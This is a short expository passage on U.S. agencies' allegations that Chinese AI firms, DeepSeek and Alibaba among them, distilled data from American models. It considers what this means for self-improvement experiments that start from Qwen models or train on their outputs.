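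Sixteen million exchanges would make a dataset about seven times as large as the SFT set for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter thinking model. The figure shows that someone thought the data worth collecting, but not how much of it went into training or how well the resulting models would have done without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly says that the disclosures do not measure how much the Chinese industry as a whole relies on distillation.

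The advisory alleges that DeepSeek used distilled data to train R1 and that Alibaba used it to improve Qwen. Many self-improvement experiments start from Qwen models, and many others use answers from R1 or Qwen as SFT data. If the agencies are right, a Qwen model that improves without a teacher may still be benefiting from what it learned earlier from a stronger American model.
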